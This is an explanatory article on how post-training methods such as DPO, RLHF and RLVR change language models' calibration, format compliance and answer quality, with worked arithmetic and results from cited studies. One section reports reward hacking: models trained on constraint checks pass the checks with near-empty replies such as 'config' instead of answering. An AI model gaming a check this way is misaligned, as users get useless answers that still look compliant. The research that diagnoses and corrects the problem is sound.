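DPO and RLHF have the same objective in theory, but they can produce different models in practice. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO satisfies the KL constraint only at the optimum and applies no active penalty during training, which makes overfitting easier. DPO also learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so if none of them contains a bare-letter answer, the data never directly compares one with a longer answer. In RLHF, the model could write a bare letter during training, and the reward model would score it. Results from DPO experiments are therefore good evidence about preference training, but they may not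 hold for RLHF with a reward model.

### From small preferences to near-certainty

Some new invented numbers for the photosynthesis question show how strong the effect can be. Suppose the reference model always answers with a letter and gives B a probability of 0.50, with the other three options sharing the rest. If B earns 2β more reward than each of the others, its weight grows by a factor of e², or 7.39:

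0.50 × 7.39 / (0.50 × 7.39 + 0.50) = 0.88

Preference training can make a model more confident without teaching it anything new about the subject. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives its favourite letter a probability of 0.50 on each, and is right on 50 of them. If the reward model adds 2β to the favourite's reward each time, whether or not it is correct, training raises that probability to 0.88, but the model still picks the same letters and gets the same 50 right.

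The same arithmetic applies to the form of the answer. Let the reference model begin with a conversational opening, such as "The correct answer is", 10% of the time and with a bare letter 90% of the time. If responses with the opening earn 4β more, their weight grows by a factor of e⁴, or 54.6:

0.10 × 54.6 / (0.10 × 54.6 + 0.90) = 0.86

The total first-token probability of the four answer letters falls from 0.90 to 0.14. Most of the probability has moved to words like "The", although the model is no worse at answering the question. An evaluator who compares only the letters now relies on the remaining 0.14, and the most probable letter may not be the answer the model would give in its text.

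Both calculations are simplifications, because the reward depends on the whole response and many different responses share a first token. They are exact if all responses of the same kind earn the same reward.

A reward gap of 2β or 4β can reflect a weak preference. Slocum and colleagues report that β typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, a gap of 2β is a reward difference of 0.2, which corresponds to raters choosing one response 55% of the time, and a gap of 4β corresponds to 60%. In the researchers' example, two responses are equally likely at the start and 80% of people prefer one of them. The optimal model then writes the preferred response 99.9999% of the time.

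These figures describe the end point of ideal training. Real runs stop before reaching it, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

### How researchers measure confidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. In a multiple-choice test, researchers usually define the confidence in an answer as its share of the probability the model assigns to the permitted letters. In the first version of the photosynthesis example, B's share was 0.78.

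The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compute:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A model that answered all 100 invented questions with a confidence of 0.88 and got 50 right would have an ECE of 38%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the figure depends on the choice of bins. A low ECE also does not make a model useful, since one that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time has an ECE of zero.

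A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Raising the confidence of every answer without changing their order leaves AUROC the same but can greatly increase ECE.

Dividing the answer letter's probability by the total for all permitted letters hides any shift towards conversational openings. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared confidence with and without this division. For Gemma 3 4B on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test, AUROC was 0.610 without the division and 0.756 with it. For GLM-4 9B, it was almost the same either way (0.832 without and 0.833 with). A plausible explanation is that Gemma puts a varying amount of probability on tokens other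 than the permitted answers, which adds noise to the raw probability.

Xie and colleagues also explain why the training objective should affect calibration. Suppose B is the right answer to 60% of a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.60. If the model instead earns one point for each right answer, its average score is highest when it always chooses B. A KL penalty limits the move towards certainty, but nothing in the reward favours 0.60. The cross-entropy argument holds only if the training data resemble the test, and chat data for instruction tuning may contain few exam questions.

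### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence is a plot in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) of accuracy against the probability the model gives the answer letters on part of MMLU. The pretrained model is close to perfectly calibrated, but calibration is much worse after post-training.

The same document compares the base and tuned models on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability. Some individual scores changed much more than the average. The tuned model scored lower on 15 exams and higher on 13. On the AP exams, which are for American high-school students, the score after post-training fell from 90.0% to 76.7% in Microeconomics and rose from 58.3% to 71.7% in Chemistry. Some of the 28 exams are short, so a few questions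 can make a large difference.

The exam prompts contained solved problems with explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter, so the base model had a pattern to copy. The near-equal averages are good evidence that post-training added little exam knowledge, but they don't measure how often the base model would have given a usable answer to a question without solved examples.

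The GPT-4 calibration plots compare the model before and after all of its post-training, so they cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, although they are often cited as proof that RLHF causes overconfidence. OpenAI said that it had fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF but disclosed little else about the training method, and it published no plot for the stage between instruction tuning and RLHF. Outsiders cannot test that stage themselves because the weights are not public.

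Most later developers have not reported calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Qwen3 and OLMo 3.

### Overconfidence stage by stage

Open-weight models allow a finer comparison when developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice medical questions to test three checkpoints that the research institute Ai2 built from Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows the error after their correction.

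| Training so far | ECE | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| SFT and DPO | 25.1% | 5.4% |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 25.2% | 6.0% |

DPO added about 10 percentage points, far more than the variation between runs, while RLVR made no measurable difference. This is much stronger evidence about preference training than the GPT-4 plots, although it comes from DPO rather than RLHF with a reward model.

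The error was already considerable after SFT. Luo and colleagues give no figure for the base Llama 3.1 8B in this comparison, but its predecessor, the base Llama 3 8B, had an ECE of 9.5% on the same questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) includes the base model in a similar test of Ai2's Tülu 3 series. Confident errors rose from 0.28% to 1.16% of answers after SFT alone, with response length held at about three tokens, and the probabilities became more concentrated with each later stage. So preference training makes models more overconfident, but some of the overconfidence in a finished instruct model can come from instruction tuning.

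In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues applied DPO to an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Afterward, its calibration was significantly worse on both MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Here too, the researchers knew the model's state immediately before preference training.

The experiment by Xie and colleagues is harder to interpret. They used the same data to train Qwen3 4B on seven tasks in three ways: with SFT, with DPO, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

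| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5% | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% | 0.785 |

Calibration error (ECE) fell with both GRPO and DPO, and AUROC dropped only with DPO, although the abstract says that both methods "degraded confidence reliability". The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so most of the loss of reliability may have occurred earlier. The table shows that SFT on the test tasks improves calibration much more than GRPO or DPO does, but not how much either of those two methods would harm a well-calibrated model.

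The researchers asked the untouched Qwen model whether its own answers to trivia questions were correct and flagged every answer whose confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the flagged share only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because most confidences lay near 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change in threshold increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

Finished instruct models differ widely in calibration, and post-training does not always make them severely overconfident. In the same study, GLM-4 9B had an ECE of 2.5% on CommonsenseQA, while Gemma 3 4B had 29.5%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, found that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated, and chose the Tülu version for their experiments because its calibration was worse.

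The chat format may also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruct models are much more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. So the different prompt formats that complicate most comparisons of base and instruct models can also affect calibration results.

### Ways to reduce overconfidence

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and divides each option's raw score by the same number, τ, before the scores are converted to probabilities. A τ above 1 moves probability from the most likely option to the others without changing the options' ranking, so accuracy stays the same. Evaluators normally choose τ using questions whose answers they know.

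Luo and colleagues choose τ without known answers. They adjust it until the tuned model's confidence matches that of a base model, using only questions on which the two models choose the same option. Where they disagree, the base model's confidence refers to a different answer and would push τ too high. Averaged over the 57 MMLU subjects, the method cut the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than ordinary temperature scaling with a small labelled set. It also worked on GPT-4o, with a Gemma base model for comparison. Such a large reduction from adjusting one number suggests that much of the overconfidence comes from a general sharpening of the probabilities.

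Xiao and colleagues trained models further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the correct letter as the response. For three DPO-trained models, expected calibration error on new questions from the same datasets fell from 16–20% to 2–7%. Accuracy rose slightly, and the models did about as well as before in comparisons of their chat responses. On a different science test, the method was clearly better than temperature scaling for two of the models. For the third, Tülu, it was no better, with an error of 6.9% against 6.8%.

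The source of the training data also matters. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on the original solutions to a set of school maths problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead used correct solutions the model had written itself, its accuracy rose to 94.6%. Training on its own text probably preserved its way of reasoning.

Slocum and colleagues changed the preference objective itself. The KL penalty combines two terms. One, the cross-entropy, keeps responses close to what the reference model would write. The other, the entropy, rewards the model for spreading its probability over different responses. Standard RLHF and DPO give both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning, the researchers' alternative, gives entropy its own weight, α, which changes the solution to:

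P_opt(y | x) is proportional to P_ref(y | x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x, y) / α)

Setting α equal to β restores the standard formula, and a larger α makes the resulting probabilities less extreme. If a question has two options, both at 0.50, and one earns 2β more reward, standard training raises the higher-reward option to 0.88, while training with α at twice β raises it only to 0.73. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, moderately larger values of α produced better calibration than both DPO and the instruction-tuned starting model, with similar accuracy. Very large values made the model's writing worse.

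For models that reason before they answer, confidence can be measured before and after the reasoning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning leaves the earlier confidence poorly calibrated but makes confidence in the completed reasoning the most useful signal for identifying reliable answers. Measuring only the probability of an answer letter before the reasoning could therefore make such a model look worse than it is. *CALIBER* (2026) trains both confidence estimates directly by adding a separate reward for the accuracy of each to the usual reward for a correct answer. The researchers first had to train the models to put their confidence between special tags so that a program could find it.

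### Style depends on the developer's recipe

The invented example assumed that raters liked the conversational opening. Whether real preference training favours such openings depends on the raters, their instructions and the other data the developer uses. Supervised training on responses that begin with a polite sentence could produce the same habit without preference training.

Post-training can increase or decrease a model's use of Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. A common explanation for why chatbots use it so often is that raters reward text that looks organised. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) supports this explanation but also reports a counterexample, in which post-training appears to have reduced the formatting. The base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote essays on the same ten topics. The base model's essays contained 28 Markdown features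 in 8,186 words, compared with 5 in 9,241 words from the instruct model.

The sample is so small that one or two essays with long lists could account for much of the difference. Freeburg also ran both models in a compressed form that fits on a personal computer. In his larger comparison of twelve models, the same instruct model produced 1.91 features per 1,000 words, more than three times its rate in the ten essays. This is still below the base model's 3.4, but much closer to it. He uses "RLHF" to mean all of post-training, so the comparison cannot show which stage made the difference.

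The other models in his test varied just as much. GPT-4.1 used 6.27 Markdown features per 1,000 words and the later GPT-5.4 used none, although both came from OpenAI. Llama 3.3 70B also used none. When instructed to write plain prose, eleven of the twelve models stopped using Markdown and the other dropped nearly all of it.

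## Training models to obey checkable format rules, and what their answers lose

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response against a particular rule during training and sets the reward. Instruction tuning and preference training can also encourage a model to follow format rules, but they don't include this check. RLVR suits constraints such as "use no commas", "write at most 100 words" or "answer with one of the following options". Models trained this way obey such constraints much more often, but their answers can become shorter and less useful.

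### From a check to a reward

To check a ban on commas, the program returns 1 if the response contains no commas and 0 if it contains any. To check a word limit, it counts the words. To check for JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, it tries to parse the text.

Suppose the prompt contains the photosynthesis question and the instruction "Answer with a single letter and nothing else." The model writes four responses:

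| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | +1 |
| The correct answer is B | 0 | −1 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0 | −1 |
| D | 1 | +1 |

The last column comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm in most of the studies below. GRPO compares the reward of each response with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

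Here the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in responses with a negative one. A limit on the size of each change, and usually a KL penalty, keeps the model from moving too far.

If only one of the four responses passes, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success has a large effect. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The method therefore works only for constraints that the model already satisfies some of the time.

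In this example the wrong answer "D" gets the same reward as "B" because the program checks only the format. A developer with an answer key could add a check for correctness, but no simple program can check whether a recipe or a letter of advice is good. A constraint checker is far more reliable than an RLHF reward model on the one narrow point it checks, but the reward model scores the whole response.

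### IFEval and IFBench

The same kind of program can also test models. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built from 25 constraint templates, including word counts, forbidden words, JSON output, all-lowercase text and a ban on commas. One template, "Answer with one of the following options", is close to the instruction in a multiple-choice test.

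Even simple checks can give wrong results. If a model has to end an email with a certain sentence and puts that sentence in bold, the added asterisks can make an exact match fail. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program checks eight versions of each response, with and without the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. This keeps an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also let an overlong response pass because the program deleted a line. GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in 76.89% of prompts by the strict score and 79.30% by the loose one.

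By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to the 25 templates. They wrote IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new templates, to test constraints that developers had not yet trained on. One template requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires at least ten palindromes. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%.

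Many of the new constraints are harder, so the gap between the two benchmarks doesn't cleanly measure overfitting. Producing ten palindromes would be difficult for most people, while avoiding commas is easy. A training experiment in the same study gives better evidence of overfitting. Adding more IFEval templates to the training data raised the model's IFEval score but changed its IFBench score much less.

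### One model after each stage

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, the Ai2 model whose calibration worsened after DPO. AlpacaEval, in the fourth column, uses a language model to judge the quality of chat responses against reference responses.

| Training so far | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 65.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 68.7 |
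| SFT, DPO and Tülu's standard RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 68.2 |
| SFT, DPO and constraint-focused RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 66.4 |

Constraint-focused RLVR raised the IFBench score by 19 points, four times as much as DPO had. The largest improvement was on constraints about individual words, with the share satisfied rising from 7.0% to 48.1%. But the AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, reversing more than half of DPO's gain on that benchmark. Tülu's standard RLVR stage caused no such fall, so the heavy emphasis on constraints probably caused it, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

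The researchers found a similar trade-off when GPT-4.1 rated responses against the original requests, with the constraints removed. GPT-4.1 rated the model's responses higher before constraint training than after. In one extreme case, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords, at least 972 words and six highlighted passages. The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never addressed the flower shop.

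### What helps with unseen constraints

The same study tested several ways to make the training carry over to new constraints. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked best, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. A larger variety of templates also helped, and the researchers wrote 29 new ones for training, which they call IFTrain.

The range of numbers used in a template during training also matters. A model trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the exact test range, and often better.

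Starting from a base model gave the best IFBench scores. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.1 when constraint training began directly after pretraining, compared with 44.6 for the Tülu version that had already been through SFT and DPO. However, the base models were trained with a template that included an instruction to reason before answering, and that reasoning may explain their higher scores. Starting from a base model also doesn't produce a good general assistant. A Qwen 2.5 7B base model trained the same way reached 53.7 on IFBench but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval.

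GRPO also did better than DPO when both were trained on the same prompts, with DPO's preference pairs built from responses that passed or failed the checks. Starting from the Tülu DPO model, GRPO reached 89.65 on IFEval and DPO reached 79.67. On IFBench, GRPO scored 30.6 and DPO scored 29.3, a difference of about four prompts. GRPO's advantage in this comparison was therefore mostly on familiar constraints.

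### Passing the check without answering the request

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* by using a program to check each response against the constraints and language models to rate, from 1 to 10, how well the response answered the request.

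Among current frontier models, those that satisfied more IFBench constraints tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, answered one request with a full explanation that was rated 9.33. When the researchers added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which was rated 2.00. IFBench counts that reply as a complete success, and at least one widely used evaluation site rates instruction following using IFBench alone.

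Published checkpoints show the same pattern. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the RLVR version satisfied more constraints than the DPO version but gave worse answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, which could have affected the answers.

Their own training runs isolate the constraint reward. They trained Tülu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. They trained each Qwen model both with and without reasoning. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

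Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since limiting how often words can be repeated makes an explanation worse. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed the check both before and after training. One prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of code, with no word used more than five times in the answer. The original Qwen3 1.7B gave a short, sensible explanation that met the constraint, but after training it answered only "config".

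*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline in Qwen2.5 7B trained on IFTrain. After 180 training steps, the reward had reached its maximum and the model's IFBench score had risen from 27.0% to 43.0%, but the median length of its answers to a separate set of prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. After 390 steps, the median was 18 words. Some responses contained only the words the constraints required.

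### Putting the answer back into the reward

The simplest remedy is to add a second reward for quality. Pyatkin and colleagues gave a bonus to responses that passed a check and scored well with a reward model, and a penalty to those that passed but scored poorly. The resulting Tülu model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to its 33.5 before this training. But it scored only 30 on IFBench, so most of the improvement on unseen constraints was gone.

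Goldstein and colleagues instead made content part of the constraints. They prompted the model to write a document on a given topic and used a language model to judge whether each section covered specified points. An answer that met every format rule but left out the content got almost no credit. Training on these prompts did not shorten the answers in the same way. It barely improved how well the model followed the constraints in IFBench, raising the score from 27.0% to 27.8%.

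Yoon and colleagues propose CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), which needs neither a reward model nor a judge. It starts from Bayes' rule for a response y, a request x and a constraint c:

log P(y | x, c) = log P(c | x, y) + log P(y | x) − log P(c | x)

The last term is the same for every response. The first term on the right is high when the response satisfies the constraint, and the checking program stands in for it. The usual reward omits log P(y | x), which is high when the response is a likely answer to the request alone. For example, "config" satisfies the constraint but is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation.

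CALIF measures this likelihood as the average log-probability per token, ℓ, under the model from before reinforcement learning. The constraint is left out of the prompt for this measurement. Two responses from the same earlier model set the limits. It writes one with the constraint in the prompt, which gives the lower limit ℓ₀, and one without it, which gives the upper limit ℓ₁. If v is the share of constraints that a new response satisfies, its reward is:

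| Likelihood of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| ℓ below ℓ₀ | v |
| ℓ from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | v + 0.1 if v is above zero, otherwise 0 |
| ℓ above ℓ₁ | 0 |

If the limits happen to come out in reverse order, there is no bonus, and the reward is v up to ℓ₁ and zero above it. The upper limit is needed because repetitive text is highly predictable. The results for Qwen3 1.7B show what happens without each part:

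| Reward during training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint check only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Check plus a bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

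Across all five training setups, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and left response quality almost unchanged at 4.59. This gain was a little over two fifths of the gain from the constraint reward alone. Using a stronger KL penalty instead worked poorly. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve the quality of Qwen3 1.7B's answers, constraint satisfaction rose by less than one point.

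CALIF also improved 40 of 45 scores on three other benchmarks, where language models judge responses against detailed criteria, while training with the constraint check alone improved 14. On two of the models, training with rewards from a language-model judge generally produced somewhat better answers than CALIF, but those answers satisfied fewer constraints. The judge used the same rating instructions as the final evaluation, which may have favoured the models trained with it.

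### Shorter answers after a ban on commas

Instruct models with no special training on constraints can also lose content when given one. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven instruct models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work or how to prepare for a job interview. They then added one of eight simple restrictions, including bans on commas, colons, bullet points and the word "the". A language model compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted one and rated both for comprehensiveness.

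Every model lost between 14% and 48% of its comprehensiveness score on average, though these two figures come from different judges. With GPT-4o judging every model, the losses ranged from 17% for Mistral 7B to 48% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Larger size did not prevent the loss, since Llama 3.3 70B lost 35% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 26%. Banning commas lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 31%, and banning the word "the" lowered it by 24%.

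Restrictions that real users might impose had similar effects. When the researchers told Qwen 2.5 7B not to open with a phrase such as "Certainly!", its average answer shrank from 448 words to 113. An evaluator who adds "no introduction" to a prompt to make the answers easier to read may therefore also make them less informative.

A shorter answer is not always worse, so the researchers looked for lost content in other ways. Ten human raters, who did not know which answers were restricted, found losses in comprehensiveness of 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen. In a smaller analysis, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in the unrestricted answers and found about half of them in the restricted ones. A second unrestricted answer would also omit some of these claims, so the restriction cannot account for the whole difference. Even so, the human ratings are strong evidence that the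 restricted answers lost information.

The measured loss depends heavily on whether the judge rates answers separately or compares them. Quality fell by 3.5% when GPT-4o-mini rated each Llama answer on its own, and by 23.4% when it compared both answers side by side. Separate ratings may overlook missing content, while direct comparison may exaggerate the difference between an adequate answer and a very full one.

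### Planning a shorter answer

The researchers attribute the collapse to planning, because the models can write long answers under the same restrictions. In a two-pass experiment, each model first answered freely and then rewrote its answer without commas or without "the". Qwen's unrestricted answer about vaccines had 402 words, and its rewrite without "the" had 323. When the original prompt banned "the", Qwen's answer had 55 words.

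| Model | Length kept in one pass | Length kept in two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

This shows that the restrictions don't generally prevent models from writing at length, although Qwen still struggled without commas. It does not establish that planning is the problem, because the second pass also gave the model a full draft and an explicit instruction to stay comprehensive. A fairer test would add that instruction to the single-pass prompt, since a model might respond to a ban on commas as if the user had asked for a brief answer.

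A second experiment used probes, which are simple statistical models that predict something from a network's internal activity. The researchers used the activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict the length of the answer. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in length that the prediction accounts for. The best R² ranged from 0.51 to 0.94 across five instruct models and was generally higher for models that lost more content.

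This result is weaker evidence of a plan than it looks, because a probe could predict length fairly well just by detecting whether the prompt contained a restriction. Two thirds of the prompts did, and restricted answers were much shorter. Such a probe would do best on the models whose answers shrank the most. A probe that predicted the length of answers to different questions under the same restriction would be better evidence.

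### Does tuning cause the collapse?

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning creates the problem, mainly because three base models showed no consistent loss under the same restrictions. These are GPT-4o's average ratings, out of 10:

| Model | Base, unrestricted | Base, restricted | Instruct, unrestricted | Instruct, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.36 | 5.88 | 8.89 | 6.59 |
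| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.82 | 6.23 | 8.97 | 4.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.01 | 5.33 | 8.28 | 6.84 |

The contrast is large for Qwen, whose base model gained 7% while its instruct model lost 48%, and modest for Mistral, whose base model lost 11% and instruct model 17%. The base models' ratings also could fall less, because their unrestricted answers were much worse. Under the restrictions, the instruct versions of Llama and Mistral still had higher ratings than the base versions. Each rating comes from a side-by-side comparison within one model, so comparisons across columns are only rough.

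A more serious problem is that the researchers report how often instruct models obeyed the restrictions, but not how often base models did. Llama's instruct model avoided commas in 99.2% of its answers. A base model that ignored the instruction and kept using commas would get steady ratings even if it wasn't robust to the restriction. The probes failed completely on base models, but this evidence is also weak because the researchers had only 30 base-model samples, compared with 120 for each instruct model.

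The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that post-training makes models produce fuller answers, and that much of this improvement can disappear when a prompt restricts their wording. It cannot show whether SFT, preference training or RLVR is responsible. Testing a series of published checkpoints, and counting only answers that obey the restriction, would help to settle this.

### Constrained decoding

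Instead of asking a model to follow a format, developers can make any other output impossible. In constrained decoding, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest:

P_new(next token) = P(next token) / total probability of all permitted tokens

In the first version of the photosynthesis example, the probability of B rises from 0.60 to 0.78 if the software permits only the four letters. The model then cannot write "The correct answer is B" or reason before it answers.

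For a longer format such as JSON, the software uses a formal grammar to work out which tokens are valid at each step. The output has the right structure as long as the model finishes it within the length limit. But the software checks only one token at a time, so it can make the model begin an answer in a way that is valid but has no good continuation.

### The cost of JSON and similar formats

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of such formats, found that they could hurt reasoning. On school maths problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in ordinary text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.9% when the prompt also specified the fields. Some of the damage came from answering before reasoning. On another reasoning task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode, a form of constrained decoding, always put the answer before the explanation.

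The same study found that JSON mode could help with classification. It made Gemini 1.5 Flash clearly better at choosing among 49 possible diseases, perhaps because it limited the model to the permitted answers. A strict format can therefore help with multiple-choice questions that need little reasoning and hurt performance on those that need a lot.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of constrained decoding. They tested ten models on GPQA Diamond, competition maths and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The table shows average accuracy for some of the models, and the change in percentage points when the prompt asked for one of the formats.

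| Model | Free text | Format request only | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models in the study lost accuracy on average. In comparisons with identical prompts, the format request lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when the models could write any token. The evidence is weaker on GPQA, where only 7 of 48 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, partly because the test is small.

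Letting the model reason first recovered most of the loss. When models answered in free text and then converted their answer in a second step, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. Built-in reasoning before the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11. The two-step method also often beat the original free-text score, for example by 7 points for Qwen3 8B on GPQA, so the second step must sometimes do more than undo the harm from formatting.

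Three of the four closed models lost nothing on average from the format request alone, but closed models can still lose accuracy. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on difficult maths problems fell from 88.7% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 52.5% with JSON. Lee and colleagues had found that the same model gained about one point on a broader set of maths problems. Their JSON format had two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, whereas Fan's long instructions also required sections on the known values, the approach and the checking of each step. Many of Haiku's answers in Fan's test were cut off at the length limit.

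Fan also asked for the same sections in plain prose. Haiku then scored 80.7%, so the extra content accounts for about 8 points of the loss and the JSON format for the other 28. In a separate run, Haiku scored 54.3% when it reasoned and formatted at the same time, and 82.0% when it solved the problem in prose before writing the JSON. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with either format. GPT-4o-mini did worst in a setting that forced it to submit its answer directly to another program. It usually skipped the reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

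## How a model turns a chosen option into a letter

A question with lettered options sets a model two tasks. The model has to work out which option is right, and it has to produce that option's letter. Swapping the first two labels of the photosynthesis question, while leaving the text where it was, separates the two:

```
Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
B. Oxygen
A. Carbon dioxide
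C. Nitrogen
D. Helium
Answer:
```

Carbon dioxide is still the right answer, but its letter is now A, so a model that answered "B" before should now answer "A". Researchers use the term "symbol binding" for this link between an option's content and its label. A model that still answers "B" may have selection bias, a preference for a letter or position regardless of the option's content. Or it may have memorised the letter from a copy of the test. The original question would have hidden either problem, because "B" was right.

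### Measuring symbol binding

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) introduced the term in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. In one of their examples, option A was pizza and option C was French beans, and GPT-3 answered A. When the two foods changed places, GPT-3 still answered A, which now meant French beans.

Their measure, the Proportion of Plurality Agreement (PPA), covers every possible order of the options. Four options have 24 orders. For each question:

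PPA = orders in which the model picks its most frequent choice of content / all orders

A model that picks carbon dioxide in 18 of the 24 orders has a PPA of 75%. A model that always answers A picks each gas in six orders and gets 25%, the lowest possible value. PPA doesn't measure correctness, so a model that picks helium every time scores 100%.

On 100 OpenBookQA science questions, GPT-2 and a small version of InstructGPT had a PPA close to 25%. The large versions of InstructGPT and Codex had about twice the PPA of GPT-3. OpenAI built both from GPT-3, training InstructGPT on instructions and human preferences and Codex on computer code. Robinson and colleagues also measured accuracy on OpenBookQA with letter answers and with cloze scoring, which shows no letters and compares the probabilities of the options' full text.

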